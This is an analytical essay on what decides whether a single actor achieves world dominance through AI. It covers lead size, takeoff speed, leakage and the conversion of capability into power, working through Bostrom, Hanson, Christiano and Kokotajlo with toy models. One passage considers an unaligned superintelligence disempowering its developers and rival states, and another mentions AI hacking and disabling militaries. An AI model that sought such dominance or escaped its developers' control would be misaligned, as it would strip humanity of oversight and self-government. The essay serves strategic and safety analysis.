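# What determines whether one actor comes to dominate through AI: lead size, takeoff duration and the conversion of capability into power

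## What is being estimated, and the terms it is split into

Several AI companies say they aim to build systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks. Some people hope, and others fear, that whoever builds such systems first will come to dominate the world. In a *unipolar outcome*, a single actor (a company, a state, a bloc of states or an AI system) gains lasting control over the world's course by getting ahead of all others. In a *multipolar outcome*, several actors keep enough power that none can dictate to the rest. Today's world is multipolar. Scholars of international relations also call it anarchic, meaning that no authority stands above the states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how a state with a decisive advantage through superintelligence could take world politics "from anarchy to hierarchy".

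A single world authority could form without one actor getting ahead of the others. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a "singleton" as any world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a world whose advanced cultures had all converged on the same values. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. But that judgment covers every route, including a world government set up by treaty, which would not show that a leader in AI can overpower everyone else. The question about dominance concerns the route in which an agency with a decisive technological lead uses it to stop others from catching up.

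The two routes can be hard to tell apart. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* recounts how a plan for shared international control after the Second World War collapsed because Stalin recognized that the American-aligned West could easily outvote the USSR and its allies on the Security Council. The Soviet side therefore saw the proposed treaty as a form of Western dominance by majority vote.

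### Having the capacity and using it

The leader's position is usually called a *decisive strategic advantage*. Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes the definition: technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". What is sufficient depends on the circumstances. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 but would not be today. The same entry distinguishes domination from destruction. An actor with enough warheads to ruin every rival has no decisive advantage in Bostrom's sense if it could not survive retaliation.

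Some later definitions add permanence. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, require the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) also includes permanence as the last step in its reconstruction of the argument for dominance, in which the leader can, beyond some point, hold its lead for good or even widen it. A country that could defeat every rival this year but would lose that ability in five years would meet Bostrom's definition but not the stricter one.

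Neither version requires anyone to actually take over. As Daniel Kokotajlo points out in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, the holder of such an advantage might be too cautious or too ethical to try, or might try and fail through bad luck. The usual example is the American atomic monopoly after 1945. In the reading group on Bostrom's book that KatjaGrace (2014) hosted in *Superintelligence 7*, one participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by striking Soviet cities early, but thankfully did not. Another doubted that it had the capacity, since the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942.

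Published estimates tend to concern different things, so it is easy to compare them by mistake. Bostrom's "more likely than not" refers to a singleton arising by any route at any date. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) gave a chance of 30% or more that one AI project, or one AI, would be able to gain a decisive advantage. He assumed a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and he left open whether the project would use its ability. He later found a serious flaw in the argument. In *The polarity problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask how likely a unipolar scenario is, given that at least one strategic, power-seeking artificial general intelligence exists. They count superintelligences, not states or companies.

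### Six terms

The *initial lead* is how far the leading actor is ahead of the others when AI reaches roughly human level. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from that level to far beyond it, and the *takeoff duration* is the length of that period. Takeoff may happen through an *intelligence explosion*, in which progress accelerates because AI systems do the research that improves AI. During takeoff, the leader loses exclusive knowledge through *leakage*, which includes publication, imitation, sales, theft and staff changing employers.

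Rivals may respond to an advance by redoubling their efforts, forming a coalition, or sabotaging or attacking the leader. Their *response time* is how long they need to notice the advance, decide what to do and act. If the lead survives these responses, the leader must still turn it into military, economic or political control, a step called *conversion*. Being much stronger does not guarantee conversion. Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States outclassed its opponents by every measure and still failed to get the regimes it wanted. The sixth term is the choice to use the advantage.

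Other writers split the question into fewer parts. Patell and Guest list three things that a rival government might doubt: that an AI-enabled decisive advantage is technically possible, that the United States is on track to get one, and that it would use one to threaten their survival. Mateusz separates the claim that such an AI could exist in principle from the claim that the United States could build it soon enough to justify the investment, and treats rivals' reactions separately. Both splits are sound, but "on track" combines the initial lead, the takeoff duration and leakage. Two people can agree that the United States is probably not on track, one because they expect fast leaks and the other because they expect no initial lead. New evidence about leaks should change only the first person's view.

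### What counts as a slow takeoff

Takeoff duration has two standard definitions, which classify the same future differently. Bostrom's is based on elapsed time. As summarized by the research project AI Impacts, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. AI Impacts adds that the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous.

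Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, defined "slow" by the growth of the world economy instead. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues for a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. (Likewise, an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year one.) Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year means 100%. At 3% a year, roughly the familiar pace, doubling takes about 23 years. So a takeoff that is slow by Christiano's test would still be an unprecedented economic upheaval, and it could be over within a decade, which makes it moderate on Bostrom's scale. Much of the debate between the "fast" and "slow" camps is hard to follow without knowing which definition of "slow" is being used.

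Economic statistics can settle Christiano's test, but they measure output, which is a stand-in for capability. If an actor seized control before its new systems had spread through the economy, output would look normal until it was too late to matter. Tom Davidson's alternative, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, stays closer to capability. It measures the time from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them.

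### Seconds and meters

"Lead" is ambiguous too. In his review, Kokotajlo gives the example of two identical cars that enter a highway by the same ramp, three seconds apart. When both are doing 10 meters per second, they are 30 meters apart, and at 30 meters per second they are 90 meters apart, but the second car still reaches every signpost three seconds after the first.

The three seconds correspond to the *time lead*, which is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. The meters correspond to the *capability gap*, which is how much more capable the leader is at a given moment. The cars' speed corresponds to the *speed multiplier*, which is how many years of progress at the pre-takeoff pace AI developers make in one calendar year of takeoff. With a multiplier of 10, a six-month time lead equals five years of progress at the pre-takeoff pace.

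Kokotajlo said he had conflated the two in 2019 and called this his big mistake. When a reader of the review asked whether the ability to dominate should depend on the gap in ideas instead of the gap in time, he answered "Maybe" and guessed that a better model would work that way. Different terms probably need different measures. Conversion depends largely on the capability gap, because a weapon's effectiveness depends on how much better it is than what it is used against. Rivals' responses depend largely on calendar time, since a tenfold speedup in a laboratory doesn't make cabinets and factories work ten times faster.

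### The chain of probabilities

The six terms fit into one formula. Fix the takeoff duration at some value t. Let L mean that one actor enters takeoff ahead, K that it keeps enough of its lead despite leakage, N that rivals neither catch up nor stop it in time, C that it can convert what remains into lasting control, and U that it chooses to do so and succeeds. With the upright bar read as "given", the probability of dominance is

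P(dominance | t) = P(L | t) × P(K | L, t) × P(N | L, K, t) × P(C | L, K, N, t) × P(U | L, K, N, C, t)

The overall figure is the average of this over the possible values of t, weighted by their probabilities. The first four factors give the probability that a decisive strategic advantage arises, and the fifth gives the probability that the actor uses it. An actor that starts behind and overtakes midway needs a separate chain, with time measured from the moment it takes the lead. Since two actors cannot both dominate, the results for different actors can be added.

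The split itself is only bookkeeping. The important part is the conditions to the right of each bar, and the common mistake is to drop them by estimating each factor on its own and then multiplying. To use invented numbers, suppose takeoff is equally likely to be fast or slow. In a fast takeoff, the leader has an 80% chance of keeping its lead and, if it does, an 80% chance of converting it into power. In a slow one, both chances are 10%. Each factor averages 45% across the two cases, and multiplying those averages gives about a 20% chance of dominance. The correct figure is 32.5%, the average of 64% in the fast case and 1% in the slow one. Forecasters who multiply averages will understate the chance of dominance wherever one underlying cause, here speed, raises or lowers several terms together.

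Other links between the terms involve trade-offs. A larger lead helps the leader, but if rivals can see it, they may try to stop the leader, so a bigger L can mean a smaller N. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes that if the United States clearly began to pull away from China, China might have reason to stop it by force while it still could, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists sabotage and targeted ballistic strikes among the possible reactions. A project that refuses to sell its innovations keeps them from leaking but forgoes revenue, and Kokotajlo notes that a less secretive competitor might then outcompete it.

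The choice to use an advantage comes last in time, but rivals' expectations about it affect what they do earlier. Patell and Guest base their proposal on this. If rival governments believed that the United States would not use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival, they would have less reason to start a preventive war before it gained one.

The decomposition can still be useful. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend that forecasters ask conditional questions of this kind, about how projections change under different strategies and investments. They also caution that clear definitions will remove only some of the disagreement about advanced AI, since people with the same training and data often reach very different conclusions.

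### Whose dominance

A single probability that "someone" will dominate can hide large differences between the candidates, most obviously in size. The 2014 reading group used an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano added in the discussion that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of total output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. A company spending a hundred times as much would need a hundredth of the increase. States start out much larger, and in a remark quoted in Kokotajlo's review, Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily; his doubts are about corporations. Kokotajlo replies that a company need not fight a government if its technology helps it capture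 its own government through lobbying and activism. Converting capability into power would then depend mostly on domestic politics.

Companies have the AI systems but governments have the armies, so it is hard to treat either as the sole actor. Patell and Guest expect this division to matter less than it seems, because governments can buy what companies build or form closer ties with them. Rivals may also assume a link where little exists. Patell and Guest report that Chinese military researchers drew connections between American state power and the abilities of Google DeepMind, the company behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo. A company could therefore provoke a response aimed at its country. A bloc, such as the coalition of democracies that Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has proposed, starts takeoff with more resources, but presumably also has more places where secrets can leak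 and more governments that must agree before anyone acts.

An AI system is a different kind of candidate because it may be inside the leading project. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, includes the case in which the United States builds superintelligence first, fails to align or control it, and the system disempowers both the United States and China. In that case, the United States has the initial lead but the AI system becomes dominant. The last term also changes when the candidate is an AI system. Dialogue Review reports Bostrom's view that many of the factors that keep humans from exploiting a decisive advantage do not apply to artificial systems.

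Two questions remain for each of these actors. The first is which of the six terms carries the most uncertainty, meaning that learning its true value would change the final probability most. The second is whether a shorter takeoff would still change the odds if the initial lead, the leaks, the rivals' responses, the means of conversion and the leader's intentions were held fixed. Bostrom's case for a single dominant project depends heavily on a fast takeoff, whereas takeoff time cancels out in the simplest model of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein. In the formula above, t appears only as a condition on other things, but that results from how the formula is written and isn't evidence for either view.

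## The view that takeoff speed decides

The standard argument that a short takeoff favors a single winner comes from chapter 5 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which compares the duration of the takeoff with the leading project's time lead. If the leader finishes its takeoff before the next project starts, it goes through takeoff alone. If takeoff lasts much longer than the lead, several projects go through it at the same time. Bostrom concluded that two projects are very unlikely to overlap in a fast takeoff (minutes to days), that several very probably would overlap in a slow one (decades or longer), and that a moderate takeoff could easily go either way.

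Even when several projects are in takeoff at once, one may come out far ahead. Bostrom gives the example of a year-long takeoff in which the leader starts six months before its nearest rival. The leader takes nine months to reach what he calls the crossover, the point after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work instead of its developers', and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. By then the rival has been in takeoff for six months and is still three months short of the crossover. Bostrom thinks the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to disable its competitors permanently.

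The example depends on progress speeding up late. As KatjaGrace pointed out in the reading group on the book, most of a project's improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. The leader gains most of its lead in the last three months, when it no longer relies on advances that everyone else can use.

Besides takeoff speed, Bostrom considered how quickly ideas spread, whether governments regulate or seize the gains, and how easily an actor that is far enough ahead can stay there. He thought AI might make secrets easier to keep, since a system whose parts all share its goals has no disgruntled employees for a rival to poach or bribe. These factors change the length of the lead, but how much a lead of that length is worth depends on takeoff speed.

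### Six earlier races

To see how long leads usually are, Bostrom looked at six twentieth-century technologies that both superpowers considered strategically important.

| Technology | First | Second | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
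| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently targeted warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

(The 36 months for the fusion bomb fit the full two-stage bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1955. Its 1953 device got only a small part of its energy from fusion.)

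Bostrom inferred that lags of a few months to a few years are typical, which is longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. Lags have shrunk over the centuries (China kept silk production to itself for more than two thousand years), and better surveillance might shrink them further. But he doubted they would disappear. If two projects try different approaches and one works better, the other may need many months to switch, even if it can watch the leader closely. A participant in the reading group objected that a government with access to the leader's code could just run it. Another replied that the follower might take a while to accept that its own technology was losing, and that the code might suit only the leader's computers.

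The table supports Bostrom's conclusions about very fast and very slow takeoffs, at least on a crude count that assumes a leader finishes alone whenever its lead is longer than the takeoff. All six leaders would have finished alone with a takeoff of one week, and none with a takeoff of ten years. In between, where Bostrom said it could go either way, three of the six would have finished alone whether the takeoff lasted six months or thirty, so a fivefold change in speed makes no difference to the count.

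Six cases is a very small sample, and all of them are physical hardware built by the same two states, often with the help of espionage. The dates also mark first demonstrations, so they show how long the leader was ahead but not how large the capability gap was. The fission bomb had one of the longest lags, yet *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) uses it as an example of a gap too small to give the leader a dominant position.

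### Why takeoff might be shorter than the lead

In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for a very short takeoff. Human researchers improve their tools but keep the same brains, whereas an AI that redesigns itself improves the system that makes the next improvement. Yudkowsky argued that this loop would probably either fizzle out or run away, because progress would seem gradual to people only if returns diminished at just the right rate. He also expected the process to be local, with one system improving mostly through its own work.

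The nickname for this scenario is "FOOM". *AI Takeoff*, an archived wiki page, defines it as an abrupt, local increase in capability over minutes, days or months. That range extends beyond Bostrom's fast takeoff to months, a duration at which he thought one actor might or might not come to dominate.

Bostrom also adopted Yudkowsky's suggestion that the difference between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the difference between Einstein and a superintelligence, according to *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage's (2015) review of the book. If so, even a system that improves steadily would cross the whole human range quickly, and a follower only slightly behind could be far less capable than the leader.

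A runaway loop inside one system doesn't by itself produce one winner, since several projects might each have such a loop. Yudkowsky's argument also depends on the claim about locality, which Hanson rejected because he thought innovation is spread across many contributors. Christiano's main objection is that an abrupt jump is unlikely, but he agreed in the reading group that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. KatjaGrace thought that people who doubt a single project will dictate the future often also doubt that one project could overtake the world in less than a month.

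Leopold Aschenbrenner applied the argument to states in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He wrote that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War, which he put at 20 to 30 years of technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. Compressing a century into a decade makes progress ten times faster, so a lead of two or three years would equal 20 or 30 years at the old pace. A one-year lead would equal only about ten years, unless the compression were much greater than he assumed.

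Aschenbrenner found it plausible that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive", since months might separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. By the Gulf War standard, this is a much stronger claim, because three months would equal 20 years of progress only with a speed multiplier of 80. But he suggested that the first superintelligences might be enough without decades of new hardware, for example by hacking older militaries and shutting them down. His claim about months therefore requires both that takeoff is very fast and that such attacks would work, and evidence about takeoff speed supports only the first.

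*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) questions whether progress in the physical world could be that fast. A more intelligent researcher saves time by skipping unpromising hypotheses, but the speedup is large only when there are many hypotheses and the evidence is noisy. Under those same conditions, the researcher must run experiments, which take time. Unavoidable delays also slow a fast researcher proportionally more. In a hypothetical case, a ten-day wait for a part makes a one-day project take eleven times as long but adds only a tenth to a hundred-day project. This is a serious problem for the idea of decades' worth of weapons development in a few months, but a much smaller one for hacking, where an attacker can run most of its tests on a computer.

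### What a fixed time lead does to the capability gap

Bostrom and Aschenbrenner both turn a lead in time into a lead in capability, and a simple model shows when that works. Suppose the follower retraces the leader's path exactly, d months behind. If A(m) is the leader's capability in month m, the follower's is A(m − d), and the ratio between them is

G = A(m) / A(m − d)

So G is just the factor by which the leader has improved over the last d months. (Ratios need a unit in which "twice as much" means something, such as the amount of research that a project's systems can do in a month. Test scores would not do.)

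Take steady exponential growth first. If capability doubles every h months, then

G = 2^(d/h)

The ratio doesn't depend on the month m, so it stays constant throughout the race. With a doubling time of six months, a six-month lead is always a factor of 2, however powerful the systems become.

Exponential growth alone cannot turn a small lead into an insurmountable one, because the ratio between leader and follower rises only if the doubling time falls. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a common version of the view, that under exponentially compounding progress any gap could only grow, and at an ever faster pace. This is true of the difference in capability but not of the ratio. When the leader goes from 2 to 200 and the follower from 1 to 100, the difference grows from 1 to 100, but the leader is still twice as capable and the follower is still six months behind.

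Suppose the doubling time falls from six months to one. With a six-month lead, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's rises gradually, because it reflects the leader's progress over the last six months. Three months after the change, the ratio is about 11. After six months it is 64, or six doublings, and it stays there if the new pace continues.

Under hyperbolic growth, a curve that some economists also use for whole economies, the doubling time keeps shrinking and capability would become infinite at some date T. No real quantity does that, but the curve may describe a takeoff for a while. If A(m) = a/(T − m), with a constant, the ratio becomes

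G = 1 + d/(T − m)

Twelve months before T, a three-month lead is a ratio of only 1.25. The ratio rises to 4 one month before T and to 13 a quarter of a month before T, even though the follower is still three months behind. An observer comparing the two projects would see nearly equal rivals for most of the race, and most of the increase in the ratio would come in the last few weeks.

Which curve applies depends on how hard further progress becomes. Bostrom models the rate of improvement as the effort applied ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving further ("recalcitrance"). After the crossover, the system supplies most of the effort, so effort rises in step with capability. If difficulty stays constant, growth is exponential and the ratio stays constant. If difficulty falls as capability rises, growth is faster than exponential and the ratio increases.

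If difficulty rises, growth is slower than exponential and the ratio shrinks. Suppose that capability grows as the square of the time since the leader began. A leader with a three-month lead is then 4 times as capable as its follower after six months, 1.8 times after a year and 1.2 times after three years. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* raises the possibility of rising difficulty as an objection to the fast-takeoff argument, and *Against racing to AGI* says a key uncertainty is whether each jump in capability will soon become smaller than the one before. The effort side of the formula is also open to doubt. Brundage reports that Grace found surprisingly little evidence of a strong relationship between a technology's funding and its rate of progress.

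The model also shows that the gap in Bostrom's one-year example depends heavily on late acceleration. Suppose capability doubles six times during the takeoff, for a 64-fold increase. If the doublings are evenly spaced, a leader with a six-month lead is 8 times as capable as the follower when it finishes. If two doublings take the first nine months and the other four take the last three, it is about 25 times as capable. The takeoff duration, lead and total progress are the same in both cases, so a forecast that gives only the duration leaves out much of what determines the gap.

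### When progress levels off

The leader may not keep improving as it has so far, because takeoff may be a single rise to a plateau. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Brundage quotes, thought that AI research could one day face "a kind of wall" of growing complexity, which human intelligence may also face. In that case, the follower reaches the plateau d months after the leader, and the ratio falls back to 1.

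The following figures come from the same model, with only the takeoff duration varied. The lead is six months, and both projects double their capability every six months before takeoff. Takeoff consists of six evenly spaced doublings, after which progress stops.

| Takeoff duration | Largest capability ratio | Time the ratio stays above 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 114 | 6.0 months |
| 6 months | 64 | 5.9 months |
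| 12 months | 8 | never |
| 24 months | 2.8 | never |

Takeoff speed determines how large the leader's advantage gets, while the length of the lead determines how long it lasts. Shortening takeoff from six months to one raises the peak advantage from 64-fold to 114-fold but gives the leader almost no extra time. With a six-month takeoff, doubling the lead to twelve months keeps the advantage above tenfold for about 13 months. Speed still matters a great deal if the leader needs some minimum advantage. A leader that needs a tenfold advantage never gets one in the twelve-month takeoff, however well it uses its time. Once takeoff is fast enough to pass that minimum, though, speeding it up further helps very little.

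*Soft-hard takeoff*, a page on the personal wiki Issawiki, contains a guess that Christiano has something similar in mind, namely that the runners-up would soon reach the winner's present level, though the winner would be further ahead by then. If progress has stopped, the winner will not be further ahead.

The leader must therefore act before the follower arrives. As *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* notes, a leader whose advantage is large enough to break into a rival's AI system still needs time to control it fully. Bostrom answers that the leader would use the interval to disable competing projects. If it succeeds, the follower never completes the path, and the model's assumption of a fixed lead no longer applies. But the advantage then lasts because the leader used it, since a leader that does nothing loses its advantage within months and so doesn't meet the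 stricter definitions that require permanence.

A leader may also want to use part of its lead to make its systems safe. Aschenbrenner argues that the United States might have to delay by six months for this in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and that a two-month lead would leave no room to do so. If capability is doubling every month, a leader that gives up three months of a six-month lead reduces its eventual advantage from a factor of 64 to a factor of 8, and halves the time it has to use that advantage.

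## The view that no one keeps a lead in a gradual takeoff

In most industries, firms advance largely by building on each other's work. They buy the same tools, read the same papers and hire from the same pool of people. Robin Hanson and Paul Christiano expect AI to develop in much the same way. If they are right, a project that draws mostly on shared ideas will struggle to get far ahead of others that draw on them too. A model in which the follower stays a fixed number of months behind the leader leaves out this sharing, because it treats each project as advancing by its own work.

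### Hanson's doubts about a runaway team

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints their 2008 exchange, which begins with an imaginary company called UberTool. The company finds a set of tools that help improve one another, keeps its main improvements secret, and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

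The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would speed up their own improvement. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a trip forward in time to see modern tools would have helped Engelbart much. Good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

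Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak, since his inventions did not speed up his own engineering enough to produce the next round of inventions. That seems right, and it means the case is limited evidence about a stronger loop. Yudkowsky imagined teams of "uploads", software copies of human brains, running ten thousand times faster than people, so that a lead of fifty minutes would be worth nearly a year of research. A discovery that made one team's uploads 50% faster might then decide who rules the world. But he conceded that such an advantage "doesn't cascade much" if groups trade so much that most of the research each one uses comes from outside.

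Hanson listed factors that affect how far the leader in a race pulls ahead. Its lead grows if past wins help it win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. The lead shrinks if information leaks, if competitors share standards, or if they need inputs from each other. Hanson thought the winners in farming and industry had gained a much smaller advantage than the first form of life, which seems to have eliminated every other, and he attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily. Projects that still feared losing could pool their efforts or buy shares in each other.

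Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether AI systems would be compatible enough to share what they learned. Yudkowsky observed that AI researchers used very different designs, so one system could hardly use what another had learned. Hanson replied that visionaries always start out with incompatible designs and that commercial developers later converge on standards. He also called it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right architecture would be enough for human-level intelligence. Later developments have supported each of them in part. Large language models acquire most of their abilities from large amounts of text, with far less hand-built content than Hanson expected. But the leading developers build them on broadly similar designs, which makes a rival's improvement easier to copy.

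Hanson (2017) argued in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* that a local explosion would require a small team's AI to become, within hours to months, better than the rest of the world put together at innovating, or at stealing resources while protecting its own. Rapid progress in AI generally would not be enough, because the other teams would be progressing too. Without such a local jump, Hanson expected law, competition, social norms and politics to restrain a rogue project, as they already restrain firms and cities far more capable than any individual.

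More recently, *What are reasonable AI fears* (Hanson, 2023) describes very lumpy advances, technologies that broadly improve abilities, and powerful technologies that one project long keeps secret as each quite rare. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum noted that the first two look correlated, since an AI able to improve itself might bring both at once. If so, the combination may be less rare than multiplying the three separate probabilities would suggest.

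### Christiano's gradual version

Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be uploads, but machine learning has advanced much faster than uploading. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Christiano took over the case for gradual progress, reviving some of Hanson's arguments and adding new ones.

Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly less capable AI before anyone builds an extremely capable one. The earlier system would already transform the world, producing almost as much economic growth and military capability as the later one would. Whoever built the later system would therefore face rivals who already had powerful AI of their own.

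This is a good argument against a superintelligence suddenly appearing in a world like today's. It is a weaker argument against a large gap between rivals, because progress can be smooth and still fast enough to leave a follower far behind. Concluding that rivals stay close requires the further assumption that they learn from the leader or from the same sources.

Funding is another reason to expect competing projects to stay close, since a project that keeps its innovations to itself depends on its investors. Suppose the world's spending on AI research doubles every year, and a secretive project has a fixed budget that pays for a fifth of all research in the first year. By the fourth year, the same budget pays for a fortieth. A company can ease this trade-off between secrecy and revenue by selling the use of a system without revealing how it works, as search engines do, although customers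 and rivals can still learn something from what it sells.

Finally, rivals can combine against the leader. A leader slightly stronger than any one rival may be much weaker than three of them together, particularly if they stop supplying it with research, parts or customers.

### Kokotajlo's challenge

Kokotajlo accepted this gradualism for the sake of argument. He argued in 2019 that one project might still come to dominate even if the future is like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, as Christiano described.

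Kokotajlo first considered how large a lead conquest requires. He compared countries using the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and in a dogfight against planes thirty years older, the newer side would keep winning until it ran out of ammunition. He concluded that at several points in the last 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world of thirty years earlier.

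Kokotajlo therefore estimated that dominance would take a lead of 3 years if progress runs 10 times faster, and 0.3 years if it runs 100 times faster. A lead of about a year seemed normal to him between technology projects, especially the rare ones with massive funding.

Kokotajlo warned that he was no historian, and his comparison favors the leader in one respect. In it, a whole country goes back in time with its factories, fuel and trained army. A company thirty years ahead in software would still have to build or acquire those things.

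The usual objection, from Hanson, is that one project cannot out-innovate everyone else combined. Kokotajlo replied with a toy model in which a project can lead without doing so. Each project discovers ideas, decides whether to publish or hoard them, and can use its own hoard plus everything public. For example, suppose nine rivals each discover 10 ideas a year and publish 9, while the leader discovers 12 and publishes none. After a year, each rival can use 82 ideas (the 81 public ones and its own secret) and the leader can use 93. The leader made less than an eighth of the discoveries but has the largest stock of ideas, and at constant rates its lead over each rival grows by 11 ideas a year.

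Whether a real project could hoard for long enough depends on how much it leaks and how soon it has to earn money. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only slightly, because people would still work in the same kinds of institutions as today. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still lagged by four years. England tried to keep its early industrial technology at home and failed, but he thought a whole economy leaks far more than an AI project does. He also did not expect much more pressure to earn money quickly, since DeepMind was then losing something like a billion dollars a year for its parent company. His claim about money is more doubtful than his claim about leaks, because an AI boom would itself make it more expensive to keep up.

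In the scenario Kokotajlo found plausible, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff. The front-runner begins a year ahead, but spying, sales and leaks cut its lead to six months. Kokotajlo equated those six months with a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. But if progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months equal only 5 to 50 years. By his 30-year standard, the lead would be enough only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

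He also considered a coalition that cuts the leader off from public technology. He argued that such a coalition would be hard to organize, since AI progress depends on rare, talented people talking face to face, and that if one did succeed, it would be another project that might dominate. The second argument is partly beside the point, because a broad coalition can stop one company from dominating without being able, or willing, to act as a single ruler. The coalition's main difficulty is that anyone can read a published paper, so its members would have to stop publishing and keep secrets across many organizations.

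### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

In January 2021, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo withdrew the central argument because it confused the capability gap with the time lead. In his toy model, a leader can keep adding to its lead in hoarded ideas, but he had estimated the lead needed for dominance in years.

Confusing a lead in time with a lead in ideas does little harm when projects share none of their ideas. Research goes faster the more ideas a project has, so the leader's margin in ideas keeps growing while its time lead stays constant. Similarly, when two cars speed up along a highway ramp one after the other, the distance between them grows while the time between them stays the same.

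Suppose that 90% of the leader's new ideas are public discoveries and 10% come from its own laboratory. Kokotajlo's revised comparison is to two cars, with 90% of the front car's acceleration coming from a wind that pushes both equally. The distance between the cars grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks dramatically because the second car is soon going fast enough to cover that distance in a moment.

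The mistake is easier to see with numbers. Suppose the leader is 90 ideas ahead and each project gains 30 ideas a year, all of them public. The follower then needs three years to reach the leader's present position. If a takeoff raises the pace to 300 ideas a year, the follower covers the same 90 ideas in 0.3 years. But the lead needed for dominance also falls, from 30 years to 3, so the leader still has a tenth of the lead it needs.

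A faster takeoff therefore shortens both the lead that dominance requires and the lead that the front-runner holds, by the same factor. Measured in ideas, both leads stay the same. The leader still needs to be 900 ideas ahead and is only 90 ahead, and it can gain the other 810 only by making discoveries that its rivals don't get. As Kokotajlo put it, keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one was during the twentieth century.

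The quantity that decides the matter is then the leader's own share of progress. If we measure everything in years of progress at the pre-takeoff pace, the lead at the end is

lead at the end = lead at the start + s × Y

where s is the share of the leader's new ideas that it discovers itself and keeps, and Y is the total progress it makes during the takeoff. (This assumes that followers keep no discoveries of their own and that nothing leaks, both of which favor the leader.) A leader that starts three years ahead and needs thirty must add 27.

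| Leader's own share | Progress needed during takeoff | Time needed at 10 times the old pace | Time needed at 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 270 years | 27 years | 2.7 years |
| 30% | 90 years | 9 years | 11 months |
| 50% | 54 years | 5.4 years | 6.5 months |

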